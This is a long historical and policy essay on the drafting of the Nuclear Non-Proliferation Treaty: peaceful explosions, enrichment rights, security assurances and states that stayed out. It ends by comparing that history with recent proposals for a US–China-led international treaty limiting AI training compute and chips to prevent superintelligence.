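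To make the ban easier to accept, the nuclear powers offered to carry out explosions for other countries. The August preamble declared an intention to share the benefits without discrimination and to charge as little as possible for the devices, with no charge for research. Foster had told Roshchin in April that the language on cost was meant to induce other countries to give up explosives of their own.

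Brazil rejected the bargain. It wanted to rewrite Articles I and II so that non-nuclear states could develop peaceful explosives themselves, and both co-chairmen refused. Mexico accepted the ban but wanted to oblige the nuclear powers to provide the explosion service. Its draft article stated that they "shall provide adequate means and facilities" for it. Countries would apply through international bodies in which non-nuclear states were properly represented, and nobody could refuse them because of "extraneous considerations", which presumably meant politics.

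The American delegation was concerned that the Mexican text might rule out direct deals between two governments and might oblige the nuclear powers to do the digging and engineering as well as supply and detonate the device. Britain, moreover, did not expect to be able to provide the service. Washington's redraft of 5 October therefore committed every party only to "cooperate to insure" that the benefits were available. The Soviets objected that the non-aligned states would want the text to mention an international body, so Washington added a sentence that mentioned one but also allowed bilateral deals. It told its delegation not to refer to the bilateral option in public. In November the Soviets proposed stating that option explicitly in the text, and Foster agreed.

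In May 1968, Mexico won back some of what it had lost. The parties now undertook to "take appropriate measures to ensure" that the benefits were available, under international observation. The January draft had provided that non-nuclear states "may" obtain them through an international body. This became "shall be able to obtain", and bilateral deals became the second option. Negotiations on the arrangements were to begin as soon as possible after the treaty came into force. García Robles valued these changes most, and judging by the text alone, they were probably the most valuable.

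The parties never set up such a service. Burr calls Article V "virtually a dead letter", and attributes this to Washington's view that the devices were the same as weapons and carried the same risks to public health and safety. The 1963 test-ban treaty was also a legal obstacle, because it forbids explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, and an excavation large enough to be useful could easily do that. American officials were already considering an amendment to that treaty in October 1967. The United States ended Plowshare in the 1970s without digging a canal or harbour. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred civil explosions on its own territory before it stopped in 1988. The 1996 test-ban treaty makes no exception for peaceful explosions.

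Article V is therefore the non-aligned states' clearest success in the drafting, but also their least valuable in practice, because the benefits the nuclear powers had promised to share turned out to be very small.

### Export controls after India's test

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. India had not joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it, but the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test embarrassed governments that had thought they could help a country with civilian nuclear technology without also helping it make nuclear explosives.

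Supplier governments had been cautious before this. Burr notes that the United States worked with European allies on export and secrecy controls for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. After 1974, the United States pressed for tighter limits on any technology that could produce bomb material. The main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the group's guidelines, members were to show restraint in exporting enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel.

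Article III of the treaty itself forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear state without safeguards. Suppliers sometimes went further and refused exports even when the buyer was willing to accept inspection. At an early review conference, according to Reaching Critical Will, several developing countries complained of restrictive export policies. Their complaint was reasonable, because they had accepted inspection partly in return for access. The suppliers could answer that the treaty's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons, and that Article IV's promise of the "fullest possible" exchange left them some discretion.

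In 2008 the suppliers used that discretion to favour a country outside the treaty. They exempted India, which had refused to join, from their rule against selling to countries without full inspection, so India could buy reactors and fuel abroad.

How much a country got from Article IV depended on what it already had. Industrial states mainly wanted to run their nuclear programs without interference, and on the whole they have. Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium in a joint company with Britain, and in 1988 the United States confirmed Japan's right to reprocess plutonium. Developing countries wanted help, and they have received a good deal of it through the IAEA, in medicine and agriculture as well as power. But Article IV has never required any government to sell them a particular plant.

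### Whether the right includes enrichment

Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent and weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Article IV protects a right to "research, production and use of nuclear energy" and does not mention enrichment. Iran and other countries argue that this right includes enrichment. American officials have replied in recent years that the treaty contains no right to enrich.

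The negotiating record mostly supports the first reading. In March 1967, Italian nuclear scientists asked whether European countries could build a shared uranium enrichment plant. Washington replied that nothing in the draft treaty would prevent one if it was under safeguards. Burr describes a similar American position on reprocessing. But the exchange with Italy took place before Article IV existed, and saying that the treaty does not forbid something is weaker than granting a right to it.

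American officials were uneasy about enrichment even then. Eight days before the reply to Italy, Washington told Britain that it would not offer its own enrichment plants for IAEA inspection, because it wanted to keep the technology from spreading. In 1968, according to the National Security Archive, a State Department analyst pointed out that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a bomb. The drafters left this gap open, perhaps because closing it would have lost them the support of the industrial states.

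Iran has tested the gap most severely. It concealed an enrichment plant from the IAEA until an exile group revealed it in 2002. Critics therefore argue that Iran cannot rely on a right that depends on "conformity with Articles I and II". In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. The 2015 agreement set the legal argument aside. Burr notes that it did not dispute Iran's claim to the right but tightly restricted what Iran could do, including by limiting enrichment to 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched some uranium to 60 per cent.

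The dispute has continued since Iran's war with the United States and Israel. In October 2026 the United States was calling on Iran to abandon its nuclear programme, and Russia's envoy to the IAEA answered that Iran had an "inalienable right" to it, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026). On 15 November Iran rejected a German demand to stop enriching uranium. Its foreign ministry spokesman said the IAEA had lost access to nuclear sites during the war but Iran had not suspended its safeguards obligations, as Interfax's *Иран отверг требование Германии прекратить обогащение урана* reports.

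By 24 November Iran was studying a proposal from Qatar and Pakistan that it again limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for partial sanctions relief and the release of frozen assets. An Iranian diplomat quoted in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран хочет сохранить уран у себя под надзором МАГАТЭ* said any agreement must recognise Iran's right to enrich, and that the uranium would stay in Iran under IAEA supervision.

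## The case that the treaty was imposed on states without nuclear weapons

Some governments thought that no wording of Articles IV, V or VI could make the treaty fair, because it restricted everyone except the countries that already had the bomb. India argued this most fully, and Brazil, Romania and China made versions of the same argument. India, Brazil and Romania could appeal to a standard that the United States and the Soviet Union had both voted for.

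### The standard of 1965

On 19 November 1965 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, which the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Committee had sponsored. It laid down five principles for a treaty. Romania later copied them into its own amendments, printed in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1967):

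- The treaty should have no loopholes through which any country, nuclear or not, could spread nuclear weapons.
- It should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
- It should be a step towards general disarmament and especially nuclear disarmament.
- It should have workable provisions to make it effective.
- It should not affect the right of states to make regional treaties.

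The critics relied mostly on the second principle. The resolution did not define an acceptable balance, which probably made it easier for both superpowers to support. At the same session, according to the U.S. Department of State, American delegates were questioning the "package" approach, in which disarmament measures would accompany the treaty.

### India's argument

Speaking for India two months earlier, V.C. Trivedi had rejected any treaty that "issues dictates only to non-nuclear countries" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Thirty-Second Meeting*, 1965). He argued that more countries were debating whether to build bombs because others already had them, so a ban on new arsenals would treat a symptom while the existing arsenals kept growing.

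Trivedi wanted the nuclear powers to stop making nuclear weapons, and to agree on reducing their stockpiles, at the same time as other countries gave up the right to make any. He did not ask the nuclear powers to act first.

Foster replied that the United States had already proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers and an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, and that it would negotiate on both whenever the Soviets were ready. This was true, but the Soviets were not interested in either measure, and the United States did not want to tie the measures to the treaty, as the U.S. Department of State acknowledges. India's main demand failed for both reasons.

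Trivedi had seen the agreed draft by 28 September 1967, when he told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that there could be no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other" (*Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). Some delegates had called a halt to weapons production unrealistic, and he answered that it was just as unrealistic to expect threatened countries to welcome an unequal treaty.

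He proposed simple changes to the draft. Every party would promise in Article II to make no more nuclear weapons. Article III was still blank, so the co-chairmen would only have to leave out the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" for inspection to apply to everyone. India preferred to inspect only the plants that produce weapons-grade material, but it would accept much wider inspection if the nuclear powers accepted the same, so those powers would in effect have decided how intrusive the system should be.

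Trivedi also noticed that Article I did not stop one nuclear power from helping another make weapons, and suggested that this might be a drafting error. The omission was almost certainly deliberate, because Britain depended on American help with its own weapons.

He asked for surprisingly little on disarmament itself. He recognised that the nuclear powers would not accept a specific programme, so he suggested an article affirming their "solemn resolve" to take meaningful measures. The duty to negotiate in Article VI is arguably stronger than the wording he proposed. India's main objection was to Article II, and better wording in Article VI would probably not have resolved it.

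Azim Husain, speaking for India, kept to the same position in May 1968, when he told the Assembly's First Committee that the treaty would stop weapons from reaching new countries without preventing the existing nuclear powers from making more.

### Brazil, Romania and China

Brazil objected mainly to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives, which it saw as a limit on its economic future. João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a former foreign minister who became Brazil's ambassador to the United Nations in 1968, later accused the great powers of trying to freeze the distribution of power in the world.

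Romania's delegate, Nicolae Ecobescu, spoke after Trivedi on 28 September. He pointed out that Article II imposed three precise duties on non-nuclear states, while the nuclear powers had offered only a declaration of intention on disarmament. Without real disarmament measures, he said, the treaty would "legalize the division of the world into nuclear and non-nuclear States", according to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament.

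Three weeks later Romania proposed that the nuclear powers promise to take specific measures to stop producing nuclear weapons and destroy the ones they had. If they had taken no such measures after five years, the treaty's parties would decide how to respond. The Soviet Union could not count on even a Warsaw Pact ally to accept the bargain without objection, though Romania did vote for the finished treaty.

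China attacked the draft from outside the negotiations, calling it a "hoax" and an example of American and Soviet "collusion", according to the U.S. Department of State. Its complaint differed from India's, since China already had the bomb and the treaty would recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. India worried about China, and Trivedi wanted inspectors to check that nuclear powers did not pass weapons on, because China had described the bomb as an encouragement to revolutionary peoples. But China had already said it would not sign, so an inspection clause could not have bound it.

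| What critics asked for | Who asked | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to the production of nuclear weapons | India, Romania, Burma | A duty to negotiate, in Article VI |
| A promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states | Romania, the United Arab Republic | Nothing in the treaty |
| Inspection of the nuclear powers as well | India, Burma | Voluntary American and British offers |
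| A binding guarantee of protection | India, Burma | A Security Council resolution |
| A ban on nuclear powers helping one another | India | Nothing |
| The right to make peaceful nuclear explosives | Brazil, India | Article V, under which nobody ever set up a service |

### The promise not to use nuclear weapons

One of the two security requests was for nuclear powers to promise not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons, and the other was for them to promise help if another country did. The Kosygin proposal of February 1966 offered the first promise, but only to states with no nuclear weapons on their territory.

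Washington objected that this condition discriminated against allies such as West Germany. The proposal also did not address the danger American officials considered most likely, blackmail by a nuclear power outside the treaty, which in practice meant China. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any promise of this kind. They thought it would reduce "the deterrent effect of US nuclear superiority", and that Kosygin's version might force the United States to reveal where it kept its warheads abroad.

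ACDA was more willing, and in late October 1966 it proposed declaring that the United States would not use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear party to the treaty unless that party was engaged in aggression with a nuclear power's support. The Joint Chiefs objected, and the question went to Johnson and Rusk, who were in Seoul. According to the U.S. Department of State, Rusk was willing to approve a slightly modified version. But the declaration was to accompany an American vote for a non-aligned resolution. The Soviets insisted on restoring Kosygin's condition about territory to that resolution, and Washington never sent the instruction.

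The First Committee then voted on a paragraph asking the Eighteen-Nation Committee to consider Kosygin's proposal and any others. It passed by 98 votes to none, with the United States, France, Spain and Cameroon abstaining. Most governments plainly wanted some promise not to use nuclear weapons, but the United States, whose agreement mattered most, would not vote for a request to consider one.

Romania's amendment of October 1967 might have offered a compromise. It would have protected every non-nuclear state that renounced nuclear weapons, even if the state had foreign warheads on its territory. Taken literally, this included West Germany, so the amendment met Washington's complaint about allies, but not the Joint Chiefs' objection. The co-chairmen left it out of the treaty.

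### India's search for a guarantee

India wanted the second kind of promise, because it had a hostile nuclear neighbour and no nuclear ally. American officials had considered something similar. In February 1966 Fisher suggested a treaty article under which the parties would give or support immediate help to a non-nuclear member attacked with nuclear weapons, unless a nuclear ally had already promised to help it.

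Rusk used Iran to explain to his colleagues why he disliked the plan. If Washington left Iran out of the arrangement because it was an ally, senators might think the administration had made an alliance without asking them, but if Washington did not count Iran as an ally, Iran might be alarmed. The Senate already thought the United States had too many commitments, and Rusk did not want to add any. He left open the possibility of consulting senators if the treaty came to depend on it.

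In April 1967 L.K. Jha, secretary to the Indian prime minister, brought the State Department two declarations that Moscow had drafted. Under the first, the Security Council would have to act immediately after a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state. The Indians were disappointed that it did not cover threats and that the Council might be slow or be blocked by a veto. The second also covered threats and mentioned the right of self-defence, but Moscow insisted on keeping the veto.

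Jha then gave the Americans his own draft, under which the United States would promise "prompt effective and adequate action" to counter a nuclear threat or attack. Under a companion paper, the guarantee would apply whoever was right in the underlying dispute. The Indian foreign minister, M.C. Chagla, was blunter. He told Foster on 21 April that India could be bombed out of existence before the United Nations had finished debating. He thought that only "instantaneous" retaliation might deter China. Foster answered that the American constitution made such a promise difficult, and questioned whether an instantaneous response was realistic.

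The U.S. Department of State learned in May that the Soviets had rejected Jha's draft. At the end of the month Rusk postponed the matter, because he thought assurances were worth giving only if they were necessary to get the treaty. China tested a thermonuclear weapon in June, and India said the problem had become more urgent.

India's condition was very hard to meet, because a promise of automatic retaliation is close to a military alliance, which India, as a non-aligned country, did not want. Some other non-aligned governments had objected in 1966 to becoming a "protectorate" of the nuclear powers. The American refusal was therefore only part of the difficulty, although the Americans never made an offer that would have tested what India would accept.

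### A promise with no new commitments

On 28 October 1967 Washington sent its Geneva delegation a draft Security Council resolution and an accompanying declaration, both of which drew heavily on the Soviet texts. The declaration referred to measures to "counter" a nuclear threat. Officials had added that word to make the declaration more appealing without adding to the obligations. Washington told the delegation that the two documents would create "no new security commitments", as the U.S. Department of State records.

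Sir Harold Beeley, a British diplomat, asked Foster whether the aim was to suggest the possibility of military action without promising any. Foster said it was, and that he had told Congress the same.

The United Arab Republic's delegate, Hussein Khallaf, had told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament nine days earlier that only a provision in the treaty itself would be effective and binding enough. Trivedi complained that the proposed assurances were a "reward" for joining the treaty. India soon lost interest in them. Brajesh Mishra, its deputy representative at the United Nations, said privately that events in the Middle East and Vietnam had shown that no assurance meant much where nuclear weapons were concerned.

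The Security Council adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968, a week after the General Assembly had commended the treaty. Ten members voted for the resolution, none voted against, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. It recognises that if a non-nuclear state were attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately. It welcomes the intention of "certain States" to help any non-nuclear party to the treaty in that situation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made matching declarations.

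The final text covered threats, as India had wanted, but it did not solve the problem of the veto. In 1968 the government in Taiwan still held China's seat on the Council. Beijing took over the seat in October 1971, so the country India feared most could then veto the action promised in the resolution.

Security assurances later became a little stronger. In April 1995, a month before the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984, which noted declarations by all five recognised nuclear powers that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties. Four of the five made an exception for a state that joined a nuclear power in an attack. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain had made similar promises to Ukraine, and had also promised to respect its borders, when it joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state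 and agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Security assurances are the best evidence for the claim that the treaty was imposed on states without nuclear weapons. Those states made a legally binding promise, and inspectors would check that they kept it. In return they got a political statement that, by the Americans' own account, created no new commitments.

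### The reply to the charge

Gromyko told Rusk that discrimination was in the treaty's nature, and he was partly right. Any treaty that stops the spread of nuclear weapons at five countries has to treat those five differently. Trivedi's own plan would have let them keep their existing stockpiles, and he admitted that these would remain a threat. The disagreement was about how much the five should give up in return for their special status.

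A better reply is that the treaty mainly benefits a non-nuclear country by restraining its neighbours. A government that gives up the bomb is safer if its rivals do the same and inspectors can verify that they have, as ACDA argued in defence of the safeguards article.

How well the argument works depends on whether a country's rivals were also giving something up. Japan benefited when South Korea joined, and West Germany's neighbours benefited when West Germany joined. India gained much less, because China, the neighbour it feared, was exempt from inspection and had refused to sign anyway. Egypt signed in 1968, but Israel stayed out.

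The non-nuclear states were also divided. When Pakistan proposed a conference of these states in 1966, the Assembly approved it by 48 votes to 1, with India opposed and 59 states abstaining.

### The states that stayed out

In June 1968 twenty-five governments voted against the treaty or abstained. All of them except India have since joined, including Brazil in 1998 and Cuba in 2002. Pakistan and Israel voted for the treaty but have never joined. A government's vote in 1968 was therefore a poor guide to whether it would join.

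| State | Part in the drafting | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| France | Had a seat but never took it | Joined in August 1992 |
| China | Refused to take part | Joined in March 1992 |
| India | Member of the committee | Never joined; tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | No seat | Never joined; tested in 1998 |
| Israel | No seat | Never joined; neither confirms nor denies having weapons |
| North Korea | No seat | Joined in 1985; announced its withdrawal in 2003; first tested in 2006 |

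France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed the treaty. France and China both joined after the Cold War and lost little by doing so, because the treaty's cut-off date had always allowed them to join as nuclear-weapon states. Under the same rule, India could join only by giving up its weapons.

Pakistan's decision on whether to join the treaty depended on India's. Pakistan offered more than once to join if India did, and it started its weapons programme in earnest after losing the war of 1971. Israel probably had its first usable devices by the middle of 1967, before the co-chairmen had submitted an agreed draft.

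North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, but suspended it a day before the required three months' notice ran out. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that only one day of notice remained. The other parties have never agreed on whether it has legally left. In 1967 Brazil and Romania had wanted to remove the requirement that a departing state explain its reasons to the Security Council, but North Korea's case suggests that the requirement made little difference.

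### How many countries have the bomb

Five countries tested nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1964. Since the treaty opened for signature in 1968, four more have built them: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. Counting Israel, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 or 20 that American officials feared in the 1960s.

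The treaty is only part of the reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons. A government that had already decided against the bomb lost little by signing, so the members were bound to include many countries that would not have built one anyway. West Germany and Japan had American protection. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons work in the 1970s largely because the United States pressured them. Iraq and Libya both joined the treaty and then tried to build bombs in secret.

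But the treaty probably helped in several of these cases. Inspection made a weapons programme harder to hide, and other governments could cite such a programme as a breach of the treaty. Three of the four countries that have built weapons since 1968 had not joined when they did so. The fourth, North Korea, had joined but announced its withdrawal before it tested. This record is consistent with the treaty having restrained its members, but also with the most determined governments having stayed out.

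### Whether a wider drafting group would have changed this

India is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that a larger drafting group would have brought every state into the treaty. It sat on the committee throughout the negotiations, and the United States gave it a draft in March 1967, five months before the other non-aligned members received the agreed text. British and American officials expected India to sign eventually. It did not, and lack of consultation does not seem to have been the main reason.

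India won one small concession through its seat on the committee. According to the U.S. Department of State, the Americans replaced "non-nuclear state" in their draft with "non-nuclear-weapon state" in early 1966, partly because the Indians had a large civil nuclear programme and disliked being called non-nuclear. India could also argue its case on production, inspection of the nuclear powers and guarantees, but it could not make the co-chairmen agree.

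Giving India a veto might have produced a different treaty, but more probably it would have produced none. The Soviet Union refused to stop making weapons material, and China and France were still building up their first arsenals. The Senate would also have been just as reluctant to take on new commitments, whoever drafted the guarantee.

There is little sign that China would have joined a wider group. After its first nuclear test, it proposed a world summit on abolishing nuclear weapons, which Rusk called a "smokescreen". The United States later offered to take part in a group exploring a world disarmament conference. In 1966 China refused to join either the group or a conference, and blamed the Vietnam War. The American dismissal of the summit did not encourage China to take part, but by 1966 China was rejecting talks as well as the treaty.

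Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each wanted the bomb because of a particular enemy, and a seat at the Geneva negotiations would not have changed that.

Brazil is better evidence for letting more states help draft a treaty. It stayed out for thirty years, during which it negotiated its own inspection arrangements with Argentina, its main rival. The two countries set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and made a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil three years later. Designing their own system made inspection easier to accept, but it was not the only reason for the change, since both countries had also returned to civilian rule in the 1980s.

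Non-nuclear governments also had an alternative to the two-power treaty. In September 1965 Italy proposed that these governments renounce nuclear weapons for a fixed period and accept inspection. When the period ended, they could resume their freedom of action if the nuclear powers had made too little progress on disarmament. The Italian delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that Sweden, India, Mexico, Brazil and Nigeria had all responded favourably to the idea, and Rusk had praised it in public.

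The American delegation in Geneva was less keen, fearing that non-aligned governments would attach "self-serving and unrealistic conditions" to the moratorium and that these would later become amendments to the treaty. Italy's plan would have given non-nuclear states a recurring means of pressure, which they lacked under the treaty until the extension conference of 1995. It would also have given India and every other signatory a date after which they could lawfully start building a bomb.

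## The case for a superintelligence treaty drafted first by the United States and China

Some researchers now want the two leading AI powers to take charge of a treaty, much as the co-chairmen did. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI development short of superintelligence. The institute is an American non-profit that studies how advanced AI might escape human control. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

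### Why start with two countries

Most work on the most advanced AI takes place in the United States and China, so no agreement could succeed without both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could therefore start the agreement, but nearly every other country would have to join for it to last.

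Under the proposal, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI. The proposal keeps the number of governments at the top small so that the agreement can change quickly. It predicts that most other countries would join once they understood the danger. The coalition could also offer them security and access to computing for permitted uses, or threaten sanctions if they refused. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, coalition members could act to disrupt the work.

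This is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the two leading powers would accept the same ban as everyone else, the kind of symmetry India wanted in 1967. The inequality would lie in who ran the agreement, which the proposal defends as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities".

Their argument is mainly about who should lead and govern the coalition. A government could accept it and still want a larger group to write the text. The best reason for the two powers to also write the first draft is probably speed, because delay would make the agreed limits less effective.

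### Limits on training and chips

Developers create an AI model by training it, which requires an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Researchers measure the total in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

The ban was strict even by the standards of 2025. According to the proposal, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could lawfully train a new model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

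Governments would enforce the limits by tracking the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed that threshold. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing clusters using supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

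The limits on chips and training fit together reasonably well. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI. At that speed, a hidden cluster of 16 would take two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. It would pass 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs approval, in about a week, so a government could hide an unapproved run more easily than a banned one.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², and the hidden cluster could do it in nine days.

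The paper therefore proposes banning some research too, including work on better general-purpose AI and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblower programmes. The paper acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because developing an idea takes much less equipment than training a large model.

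The halt might last for decades. One possible condition for lifting it is years of success in solving problems of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The authors suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

### A ban that waits for a warning

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a looser arrangement in 2024, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control, but could continue it until then.

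Two competing governments would find this easier to sign, because neither would have to stop anything immediately. But they would still have to agree on what counts as too close, possibly just when one of them was ahead. Scher and colleagues object to waiting in general, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones.

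### A second draft, and what it leaves to annexes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is another draft treaty, published on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the institute's leading figures. It has the same main limits on training and chips, but a different governing body. Its fifteen-member Executive Council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States and China could each be outvoted.

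The website's authors say they are not policymakers or experts in international law. They leave many details to annexes they have not fully written, including a precise definition of an AI chip, the list of chipmaking equipment, and the initial rules for monitoring training runs. They compare this with the NPT, which left the details of inspection to agreements between each country and the IAEA. They also think a real treaty might leave out the numerical limits, which they included to make the draft more concrete.

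Notes to the preamble and Article I cite the NPT's near-universal membership and the countries that built bombs outside it. Another note covers the NPT's drafting only by naming the Eighteen-Nation Committee as the place where governments negotiated it, and doesn't mention the co-chairmen or their private talks. The authors expect "the international community" to draft the real treaty, which sounds like a larger group than two governments.

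The next three parts apply four steps from the NPT negotiation to the website draft. This is an inference from the record of 1965–68, not a summary of either group's plan.

### Agreeing on the ban in private

The United States and China could begin by agreeing on the central prohibition in private, as Washington and Moscow did in 1966. The central prohibition in the If Anyone Builds It draft is Article I, under which each party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence". If both governments wanted a treaty, they could probably agree on that sentence quickly.

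By itself, though, the sentence would prohibit very little. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test a system for that. Under the treaty, a developer who exceeds the numerical limits in Article IV without permission is therefore presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The ban depends on those limits, and the two governments would have to negotiate them before they knew what they were banning.

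The number would also go out of date. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the negotiation took about three years, as the NPT's did, developers could reach a given capability with one twenty-seventh of the computation by the time anyone signed. A limit that looked safe in the first draft might then be much too high. The two governments could leave the number blank until the end, or agree in private on how to lower it.

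Under Article III, the director-general of the treaty's International Superintelligence Agency could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the Executive Council approved it. This is much quicker than amending the NPT, but the United States and China might not like it. Washington and Moscow insisted on a veto over NPT amendments, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing letting a council majority set limits on its AI industry. The United States and China would more likely choose something close to the council Scher and colleagues propose, which would start with just the two of them.

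### Leaving inspection blank

To table the website draft without its inspection provisions, as the co-chairmen did with theirs in August 1967, the two governments would have to cut much more than one article:

| Article in the website draft | What it contains | Closest part of the NPT | What a first joint text might include |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The ban on superintelligence | Articles I and II | All of it |
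| II | Definitions, and the presumption about unauthorised training | The definition of a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX | All of it |
| III | A new agency and its council | None, because the IAEA already existed | An outline |
| IV | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, reports on smaller runs, and exceptions | Articles II and III | The ban, but not the reporting rules |
| V | Large chip clusters moved to declared facilities within 120 days | Article III | Nothing |
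| X | Challenge inspections | Article III | Nothing |

Article IV would be the most awkward to divide. Its first paragraph bans large training runs, and its second requires parties to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start, hand over all the training code, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. Companies would probably object strongly to disclosing their code, and governments hoping to build their own AI industries might too. If the two powers left out the second paragraph at first, other countries could consider the ban before arguing about trade secrets.

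Those countries could then suggest ways to fill the gap. They might object to the 120-day deadline in Article V, which resembles the "guillotine" that Belgium wanted to avoid in 1967. The European Union might ask to negotiate a single inspection agreement for all its members, as Euratom did. Governments in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have more bargaining power than Belgium had, because tracking new chips would depend on companies in their territory.

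But the United States and China could leave blank only the inspection terms for other countries. They would have to agree privately on how to inspect each other, because neither would be likely to announce a ban before knowing how it could check the other's compliance. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about other countries' reactors, whereas an AI treaty would be mainly about American and Chinese data centres. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

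This would be a much harder private negotiation than the one in 1966. It would also give other countries less to decide, since they would probably struggle to get better terms than the two powers had accepted for themselves.

### Concessions and interpretations

The United States and China could leave some concessions out of their first AI draft and offer them when other countries ask, as American officials planned to do with peaceful nuclear energy. Article IV of the AI draft would let two-thirds of the council permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The two powers could omit these exceptions at first and add them when other countries objected. They could also begin with a council of two and offer elected seats later.

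The preamble could also become a source of demands. Its phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI commits nobody to much, rather like the disarmament language in the preamble of August 1967. A country in Mexico's position might propose moving the phrase into an article and making it a duty to provide computing or models. Washington and Beijing could prepare an answer in advance, and the Mexican case suggests that they would accept the article but soften its verb.

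Holding back too many concessions is risky, as the Romanian and Swedish complaints of November 1967 suggest. Governments that suspected the tactic might not be grateful for the concessions.

As a last step, each power would explain the treaty to its own allies without asking the other to agree. Article I is an obvious provision to handle this way, because it obliges each party to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other parties to prevent non-members from developing superintelligence. A U.S. ally would want to know whether this could draw it into sanctions or an attack. Washington might answer that the word "or" lets a party stand aside, while China could tell its own partners that only peaceful measures are reasonable.

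Foster and Roshchin used this kind of silence to deal with American warheads in West Germany. In a superintelligence treaty, silence about what counts as prohibited training would be more dangerous, because each side might think the other was cheating. It would be safer to limit silence to questions about alliances and settle the technical terms explicitly.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

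The two governments are not known to be negotiating limits on AI development. Their officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in May 2024, in Geneva. The Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

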